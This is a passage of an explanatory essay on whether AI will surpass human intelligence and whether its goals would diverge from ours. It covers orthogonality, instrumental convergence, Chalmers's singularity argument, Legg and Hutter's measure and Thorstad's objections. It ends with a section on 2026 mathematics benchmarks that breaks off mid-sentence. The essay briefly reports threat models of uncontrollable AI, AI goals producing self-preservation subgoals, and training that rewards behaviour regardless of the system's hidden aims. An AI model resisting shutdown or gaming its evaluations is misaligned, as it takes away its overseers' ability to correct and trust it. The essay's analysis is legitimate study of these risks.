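# Will advanced AI be more intelligent than humans, and would its goals differ from ours?

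## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks people do by thinking. Some of its founders expected machines to eventually become more intelligent than people, and a few of them asked what the machines would do then. The best-known argument that AI could endanger all of humanity grew out of that question. It combines a forecast that AI will become more intelligent than humans with a claim that its goals would differ from ours, and a person can accept either one while rejecting the other.

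I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made both parts of the argument early. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good described a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

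The proviso about docility later became the centre of the argument. In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) insisted on separating what a powerful AI could do from what it would want to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then supplied much of the vocabulary. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources.

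### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will come to exceed human intelligence in general.
2. People could not reliably control such a system.
3. Intelligence does not guarantee goals that are acceptable to people.
4. The system's goals are likely to conflict with human goals.
5. So building such a system is dangerous.

The words "in general" in premise 1 exclude narrow systems such as chess programs, which have beaten the best human players for decades but can only play chess. General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though people disagree about how coherent this concept is. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

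The argument has separate premises for control and goals because either premise could be false while the other is true. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a system which robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, while enough safety measures might still contain a system with unintended objectives. So premise 4 could be true and the danger still slight if premise 2 were false. The reverse also holds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, which leaves open what the systems would do next.

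Published versions of the argument divide it into different premises, and some obscure premise 4. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Neither premise makes conflict likely. The commentary *Defending Alignment* repeats another two-premise version, from Cappelen and colleagues. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise includes all the claims about goals and control without stating them separately.

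In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts makes the claim about goals a separate step in the argument. The step is that the outcomes goal-directed superhuman systems want will "probably" be about as bad as an empty universe by human standards. Grace also makes explicit an assumption that the five lines above leave unstated, that such systems would be goal-directed at all. Premise 4 assumes this when it refers to "the system's goals".

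### Intelligence, goals and motives

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Ana and Ben, for example, are equally skilled drivers. Each predicts where traffic will build up, plans a route around it, and picks the lane, speed and petrol stop that will get the car there on time. In this instrumental sense, an agent's intelligence is how well it achieves its goals, whatever they are. Müller and Cannon object that premise 1 relies on a richer notion of intelligence that includes reflecting on goals, so the premises use the word in different senses. This objection bears on whether intelligence determines goals.

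A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Suppose Ana is driving to the airport to catch a flight to see her sister. Seeing her sister is her final goal, and reaching the airport is an instrumental goal. Ben is driving to the coast, and his final goal is to swim in the sea. Ana and Ben have different final goals, but both have getting petrol as an instrumental goal. The same activity can also be a means for one agent and an end for another. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of one person who learns carpentry because they need a table and a neighbour who learns it because they enjoy it.

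A *motive* is any standing disposition that moves an agent to act, including drives, emotions and rules of conduct as well as goals. Ana follows a rule when she stops her car at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning. Ben acts on emotion when he speeds up because another driver overtakes him, and he regrets it afterward. The difference between goals and other motives will matter for AI, because a system could have a safe goal and a dangerous habit, or a strange goal that a firm rule keeps within bounds.

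*Goal divergence* means a difference between an AI's goals and human goals that would lead the AI and humans to favour conflicting outcomes. Two people who want to go to different places have no conflict if they take separate cars, but they do if they share one. Similarly, an AI that cared only about proving theorems would have goals unlike almost anyone's, but whether they diverged from ours would depend on how much computing power and electricity it wanted, and on who else wanted those resources.

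Yudkowsky uses a similar drive to show what an onlooker can predict from someone's intelligence. A local friend is driving a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns, but can confidently predict where the car will stop. To do that, the visitor has to know both that the friend drives well and that the friend is heading for the airport. A visitor who knew only that the friend drives well could predict only that the car would end up wherever the friend wanted.

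### What is possible and what is likely

Premise 3 concerns what is possible. It rules out a guarantee. Premise 4 concerns what is likely, and the conclusion needs it.

Driving skill does not stop taxi drivers from taking passengers to the wrong town, so the counterpart of premise 3 is true of them. People still take taxis because the fare, the licence and ordinary decency make drivers far more likely to go to the address requested than anywhere else. Premise 3 could likewise be true of superintelligent machines, and premise 4 false, if something about the way people build them had a similar effect. The argument does not strictly need premise 3, since premise 4 already implies it. Premise 3 is included to answer people who think that a sufficiently clever machine would automatically be good, and who would therefore dismiss premise 4 before looking at any evidence for it.

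A calculation in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, shows how little follows from the mere possibility of a kind of mind. Roughly two to the power of a trillion possible minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that *all* of these minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* of them does it has that many chances to be true. We therefore need almost no evidence to say that some possible superintelligence would wipe us out, or that some possible superintelligence would devote itself to human welfare. Since nobody builds a mind by drawing one at random from that space, estimating the probability of either outcome also requires a claim about which minds a given method of construction tends to produce.

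Bostrom explains in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible. It does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. The gap between possible and likely is therefore not reassuring in itself, and any claim about which goals are likely needs a separate argument.

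Some made-up numbers show how much the risk depends on the chance of conflicting goals. Suppose someone gives premise 1 an 80 per cent chance, and a 50 per cent chance that people could not control the system if it came. If they put the chance of conflicting goals at 10 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. If they put it at 90 per cent, the result is 36 per cent. Complete certainty about premise 3 changes neither figure. Most people would still consider a 4 per cent chance of an uncontrollable and hostile superintelligence dangerous, and Müller and Cannon accept that a harm this large deserves discussion even at very low odds. "Likely" in premise 4 therefore need not mean "almost certain", but it must mean some definite probability, which cannot be derived from premise 3.

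People often leave out the step from what an AI could do to what it would do, in arguments both for and against building one. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the fallacy of the giant cheesecake: a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, therefore the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. That doesn't follow without a reason to think the superintelligence would want to bake them. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in "a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build it" and in "a powerful AI could save millions of lives with new medicines, so we should". Both depend on the unstated premise that the AI would decide to do so.

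Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, even if its intelligence leaves its goals open. We can know what its designers were aiming for and trust that they succeeded. If it was made by copying a human mind, we can expect it to keep some of that person's motives. Or we can work out which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal, as petrol serves both Ana and Ben. Recent arguments for premise 4 rely on the third method and on doubts that designers will succeed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, warns that goals that seem harmless can lead to dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation, and that a system may not learn the goal it is given, even if that goal is perfectly specified.

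Most of the disagreement seems to be over claims like these, about causes and about the future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series that has featured many AI researchers. They collected 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions on existential risk, paired them, and looked for where the reasoning diverged. About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were over what causes what, 26 per cent were over forecasts, and only 11 per cent were over values. One common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which is premise 4. Optimists tended to answer that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which denies premise 1, or that AI lacks the drives that would motivate harm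 because it is designed rather than evolved, which denies premise 4. The podcast's guests don't represent any particular population, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### Three claims about intelligence and goals

Premises 3 and 4 draw on three different ideas about how intelligence affects goals, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

**Intelligence makes goals better.** On this view, a mind that understood enough would recognize what is worth wanting, and would want it. Greater intelligence would then make AI safer, and premise 3 would be false.

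**Intelligence makes goals worse, from our point of view.** On this view, greater intelligence itself causes an agent's goals to diverge from human goals, making the agent more alien or hostile. If this were true, premise 4 would follow from premise 1 with almost no further assumptions.

**Intelligence does not determine goals.** Learning to drive better does not determine whether Ana goes to the coast or Ben goes to the airport. The orthogonality thesis is the same kind of claim about intelligence and goals, and premise 3 consists only of that claim.

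The claim that a superintelligence could want anything does not imply that it will not want what we want. Listeners often hear the first claim as the second, and premise 4 then seems to need no argument. The *Orthogonality* page, written from a position about as pessimistic as any in the field, rejects this inference. It states that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with one objective or another, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. It does hold that present methods favour strange and unintended preferences, but treats that as a separate point.

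### How a language model gets made

An AI's likely goals may depend on how it is built. Today's leading AI systems are based on large language models, and developers build them in stages.

The first stage is *pretraining*, which means training a model to predict a large body of mostly human-made text and other data. The model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares the guess with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

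loss = −log p(next token, given the tokens before it)

A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7 (in natural logarithms), and a model that gave it one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. To predict human writing well, a network has to learn grammar, facts, and a good deal about how people reason and what they want, since writers' aims affect what they write next. The trained network can continue almost any document, such as a sermon or a ransom note, but it does not yet behave consistently as anyone in particular.

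*Fine-tuning* narrows this range. Developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically conversations in which an assistant responds the way they would like. The training calculations can stay the same as in pretraining, but the new examples make one kind of speaker, a helpful assistant, far more probable than the rest.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely and lower-scoring behaviour less likely. Instead of copying text, the model produces its own answers or carries out a task with many steps, and receives a score for the result. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they would prefer and scores answers accordingly. In another, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers often mix the training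 stages or go back and forth between them.

The stages could shape motives quite differently. Pretraining exposes a model to the motives of millions of human writers, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including methods that no human writer ever described. The score depends on the model's behaviour, not the reason behind it. Similarly, a driving examiner who marks only whether drivers reach the test centre will give full marks to both Ana, who wants to drive well, and Ben, who wants only the licence. The examiner will learn of this difference only after the test, if at all.

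## Whether intelligence above the human level is possible and to be expected

Premise 1 is the forecast that AI will exceed human intelligence in general. This assumes that people and machines can be placed on a common scale. IQ is not that scale, because an IQ score compares one person with others who took the same test, with the average set at 100. It would be of little use for describing a machine that does arithmetic a billion times faster than any of them but cannot tie a shoelace.

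### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter, both AI researchers, condensed this from definitions that psychologists and others had proposed, so that it would cover people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They then turned it into a formula.

The formula treats everything an agent might do as a game in which the agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when somebody tosses two coins, and earns a reward for guessing right. An agent that always guesses "one" wins half the time, and an agent that always guesses "two" wins a quarter of the time. To get an overall score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's expected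 winnings across every game of this kind that a computer could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A person pressing keys fits this description as well as a program does.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
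- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
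- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

For example, an environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, while one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Earning half the available reward in the simple environment therefore adds about 16,000 times as much to the score as playing the complex one perfectly, so an agent cannot score well by mastering a single intricate game. As Legg and Hutter point out, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent if somebody changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

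Adding up performance across many environments also stops luck from counting as intelligence. Suppose a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or no?" Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, but the man has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. By then an intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, while a less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because a player with that evidence should expect it to succeed.

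Simple environments get more weight partly because there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and partly because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but one fourth-degree polynomial that also fits those four numbers gives 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and the weights similarly favour agents that expect simple patterns.

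The weighting of environments is also the part of the measure most open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to set the weights. If one agent does better in simple environments and another does better in complex ones, changing the weights can reverse their ranking. An agent is sure to rank at least as high as its rival under any weights only if it does at least as well in every environment.

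The measure is also hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it. So nobody can use the formula to compute a score for a person such as Kasparov, though it does give "more intelligent" a definite meaning in the instrumental sense. The richer sense that Müller and Cannon have in mind concerns goals.

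The argument about AI doesn't require measuring intelligence with a single number. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how to restate it in terms of particular abilities, such as programming or scientific reasoning, that people and machines may have to different degrees. David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects much of what Chalmers concludes, accepts this approach. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), he suggests bundling together a hundred IQ tests, school exams and AI benchmarks. If machines far outperformed people on the whole bundle, being told that it doesn't measure intelligence would not be very reassuring.

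Defining intelligence requires deciding which abilities count. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that this is partly a decision about what is worth doing, because "intelligent" is a term of praise as well as a description. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to "economically valuable work", which excludes anything people don't pay for. Other definitions exclude physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. A system could pass some of these tests and fail others, so people might agree about everything it can do but disagree about whether it is "more intelligent than humans".

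### Three standards of comparison

The answer also depends on which humans we compare the machine with. One standard is a typical person. A much higher one is the best expert in each field, which no single human meets, since the best surgeon is not also the best mathematician. For most purposes, a whole institution, such as a research laboratory or a government department, with its staff, records and equipment, is a higher standard still.

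Chalmers uses a different scale. He defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. An AI+ could still be worse than the best expert in each field, because the most intelligent person alive would be worse than specialists in most subjects.

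A chess engine beats both a typical person and the world champion at chess, and would beat a team of grandmasters conferring over each move. It therefore meets all three standards in chess, but falls short of a typical person in every other field. A system described only as "superhuman" may likewise surpass humans in just one field.

A large company can design an airliner, which no engineer could do alone, so in its own line of business it exceeds both the typical person and the best expert. But it has no advantage on problems that a single mind has to work through. A company's board would not find a better chess move than its best player could alone, and would take longer. People have lived for centuries alongside organisations that can do far more than any individual, although these consist of people, who need wages and can refuse orders.

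A human mind running 100 times faster than normal would get through a year of thought in under four days and a forty-year career in less than five months. If the mind belonged to Ana, an ordinary driver with an ordinary education, none of her thoughts would be cleverer than before. For this reason, Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. Still, Ana could complete ten years of study in just over five weeks and then start on another subject. She would soon know more than any typical person, though she might never match the best mathematician, whose advantage may not come from hours of practice.

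Whether fast Ana could outperform an institution would depend on the work. She could do as much thinking as a hundred people without needing to hold meetings. But she could not be in two conversations at once, and she would have to wait almost two years of her own time for a laboratory experiment that takes a week.

The argument about risk depends on AI meeting a higher standard than the lowest of these. People trying to control an AI would work through institutions, with help from experts and other machines, so a system that was merely more intelligent than a typical person would not make premise 2 plausible.

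### The objection that human intelligence is specialised

Some researchers think that "general intelligence" is a confused idea, in which case premise 1 is confused too. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and was for years a leading AI researcher at Meta. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. As one example, LeCun said that humans are bad at chess because a good player has to explore a branching tree of possible moves, and the human brain has too little memory to search it broadly.

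Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures, is the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he is impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

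In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that a brain could learn anything computable even with unlimited resources, and they argue that real people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We feel general, they say, because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good only by comparison with other humans, and a program that plays much better is not especially hard to write. Evolution equipped us for the skills that survival required, such as walking and seeing, which feel easy to us but have been very hard for computers, while the reverse has been true of chess.

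They reject most definitions of AGI. Doing well in every computable environment is not feasible with finite resources. Matching a well-educated adult is feasible but not general, since adults are specialised. Outperforming people at most valuable work is hard to assess, because it would take an ever-growing set of tests.

Part of this case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats every other when we average over all possible problems. That average gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, which vastly outnumber the rest. People never need to solve such problems, and neither would a dangerous AI. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula gives more weight to environments with short descriptions. The practical version of the argument is stronger. With a fixed amount of energy and computing power, a system that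 uses all of it to predict how proteins fold should do better at that than one that also has other tasks.

Hassabis's reply doesn't settle much either, because a 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory and the right program. This kind of generality does little to explain why people are more capable than home computers, or to show whether some machine will be more capable than people. Premise 1 concerns the tasks people care about, and both sides agree that humans can learn a wide range of those.

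Goldfeder and colleagues dispute little of premise 1, judging by the goal they propose in place of AGI. They call this goal superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They present it as a target for the field, "potentially realizable" by the methods they favour, not as a forecast. But an AI that could learn to beat the best expert at any human task would be capable enough to concern anyone who worries about premise 1, whether or not it counted as "general".

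The rest of the objection concerns the form such AI would take. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the strongest systems to be specialists, which engineers would combine where necessary. A collection of separate specialists might be easier to supervise than one system that does everything, because each could lack the skills to cause trouble outside its field. That would matter to premise 2, but it would matter less if the specialists were parts of one system. Goldfeder and colleagues note that many large models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

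LeCun also doubts that language models are the right route, because errors can accumulate as they generate text. If a model has a fixed chance *e* of going wrong at each token, and a single error ruins the answer, its chance of getting *n* tokens right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500. But the formula assumes that mistakes cannot be repaired, and a model can sometimes repair them, for example by running its own code and correcting it when it fails. Benchmarks of how long and difficult a task AI can finish are better evidence on this point.

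### Chalmers's argument

Showing that "more intelligent than humans" makes sense does not show that we should expect it. The most careful philosophical argument that we should is the one Chalmers gave in 2010, using the ladder of AI, AI+ and AI++:

1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will one day exist.

Chalmers adds a loose timetable in which AI arrives within centuries and each later step takes decades at most. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument and wrote about it for the technology think tank IEET, took this to exclude anything that might get in the way, which would make the conclusion nearly empty. In the published paper, the term is narrower and covers only things that stop intelligent systems from using their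 ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. If people turned out to lack that ability, this would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater.

**Human-level AI is possible.** Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking so. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such a simulation, a whole brain emulation, would be as intelligent as the person it copied. (Whether it would keep that person's motives is another matter.)

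This argument faces several objections. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that thinking depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could carry out. Chalmers answers that if a brain can use such processes, an artificial system might use them too. The philosopher John Searle holds that a simulation could behave exactly like a person and understand nothing. Chalmers replies that behaviour is enough for this argument, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The argument would fail if something non-physical helped to control the brain and no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some non-physical views of consciousness, thinks there is little evidence for this.

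The other reason is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Evolution's success is good evidence that such intelligence is physically possible, but weaker evidence that we can build it soon, because evolution may have needed an enormously complicated history or extraordinary luck. We cannot infer how lucky we were from its success on Earth, since we would not be here if it had failed.

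**Some methods that reach the human level will go past it.** Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation only resembles the original person more closely. But if a learning program reaches the human level, people can improve its algorithm or train it for longer, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at that level.

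Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which is the kind of method Chalmers considered extendible. One reason for doubt is that pretraining teaches a model to predict human writing, and a perfect imitator of people would do no better than the people it imitates. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Goldfeder and colleagues, writing as sceptics, agree that systems can surpass human performance without imitating anyone if they pursue a well-defined objective through self-play or large-scale exploration in simulation. It is an open question how many valuable tasks have objectives clear enough to train on.

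AI might reach the human level and stop there if humans are already close to the maximum possible intelligence, or if higher levels exist but there is no path to them from here. Chalmers sees little reason to believe either claim, though neither is impossible. On the first, he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently arrived at such a limit.

**Greater intelligence will build greater intelligence still.** This step is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a slightly better one. It works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports this thesis with the example of Alan Turing. In his view, the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing could design a computer while the average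 person could design nothing of importance.

In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Earlier enthusiasts were bolder. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the young Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion by 2021, but later dropped that estimate.

### Speed, memory and copying

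We also have reason to expect machines to surpass us even if none of their individual insights is better than a human one. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while an AI can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as its owners will pay for. Brain emulation is not clearly an extendible method, but Chalmers notes that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, and so might help produce AI+ sooner.

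Memory matters as well as speed. LeCun says people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough of the tree of moves in mind. People cope with the growth of knowledge by specialising, so a chemist may not know of the theorem that would solve their problem. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that artificial agents excel at maintaining large stocks of knowledge, and that this could ease one cause of the slowdown in research.

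The biggest difference between AI systems and people may be that a trained AI system can be copied. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and training a second one takes just as long. Training an AI system is expensive, but a second copy needs only the hardware to run on.

People disagree about how much the extra copies would add. In a 2025 forum discussion, *rebooting the singularity*, a co-author of Forethought researcher Tom Davidson imagines making many copies of a talented AI researcher called Ava, and compares this with hiring the same number of new people. The copies would arrive with no new ideas or training, but they could retrain and work on different problems. New recruits would get worse on average as the company ran through the best candidates. A commenter agrees that a few Avas would be very useful, but thinks that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her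 blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. Both may be right, depending on the number of copies. Even if the commenter is right, AI would have an advantage that no human team has, and a developer could reduce the groupthink by copying several different systems.

Faster computers could also shorten the time needed to build still faster ones. Suppose that AI researchers as capable as humans need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the new computers, they would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If this pattern continued, the total time would approach four years, at which point speed would become infinite. Chalmers points out that physics rules this out, but the calculation shows why some people expect AI to advance very quickly from human level to something far greater.

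### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth rarely lasts. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to accelerating growth, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

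Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount yielded less than one. Computer hardware improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the research effort behind it grew eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI does not remove this problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder for AI to find too.

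Bottlenecks are a further obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's running time without limit, but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the program will never run more than ten times as fast. AI research depends on mines, chip factories and power stations as well as on thinking, so a much faster thinker would spend much of the time waiting for them. Chips also face physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

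Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

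This last argument depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so equal gains in points multiply a player's odds by equal factors. Chess programs that improved linearly in points therefore improved exponentially in odds. Chalmers concedes a version of the same problem, that an explosion on one scale of intelligence may not be an explosion on another. Thorstad's remarks on Turing are harder to answer. One example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements, is little evidence that returns would hold up through a hundred rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers himself had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

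### Gradual passage beyond the human level

None of these obstacles has any particular connection with the human level. In Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so there is no explosion, but if the process began with a machine as intelligent as the best human, it would still end with one about 21 per cent more intelligent. Chess programs' ratings rose only linearly while computing power grew exponentially, but they still passed the world champion's rating and kept rising.

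Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial intelligence may "meaningfully approach" the human level, but not that it will exceed it. He also allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If AI were already close to the best human experts, an advance that small might be enough to surpass them.

Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis now rely on this weaker claim. *rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and holds that the weak version has better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for safety. In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained about people who retreat to a weaker version. Thorstad said that to predict growth that does not accelerate, and that leads to something well short of machines orders of magnitude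 beyond us, is to make "an entirely different claim", which needs its own discussion. That is a fair criticism of anyone who once predicted an intelligence explosion. But premise 1 is only that AI will come to exceed human intelligence in general, at whatever speed and by whatever margin.

The speed of improvement still matters a great deal after machines match the best human experts. If a machine's intelligence then grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take 35 years to double and almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. If it doubled every two years, the thousandfold increase would take 20 years. It is unclear, though, exactly what "twice as intelligent" or "a thousand times as intelligent" would mean.

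## How AI systems compare with people at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but leading models were still producing office work that a manager would send back. Whether AI outperforms people depends on the task and on whether it is compared with a typical person, the best expert in each field, or an institution.

### Mathematics

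FrontierMath is a benchmark of what the research group Epoch AI calls "extremely challenging math problems with automatically verifiable answers". Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become too easy to measure further progress.

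The relevant standard is the best expert in each branch of mathematics, and probably no living mathematician could match that score alone. But someone had to know the answer to each problem before it could go into the benchmark, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can match the experts.

Unsolved problems don't have this limit. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles one of them, the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. For example, spinning a globe moves every point except those on its axis. The operator maps the axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. If coordinates can be complex numbers, every linear operator on a finite-dimensional space of at least two dimensions has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones,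 the origin alone and the whole space.

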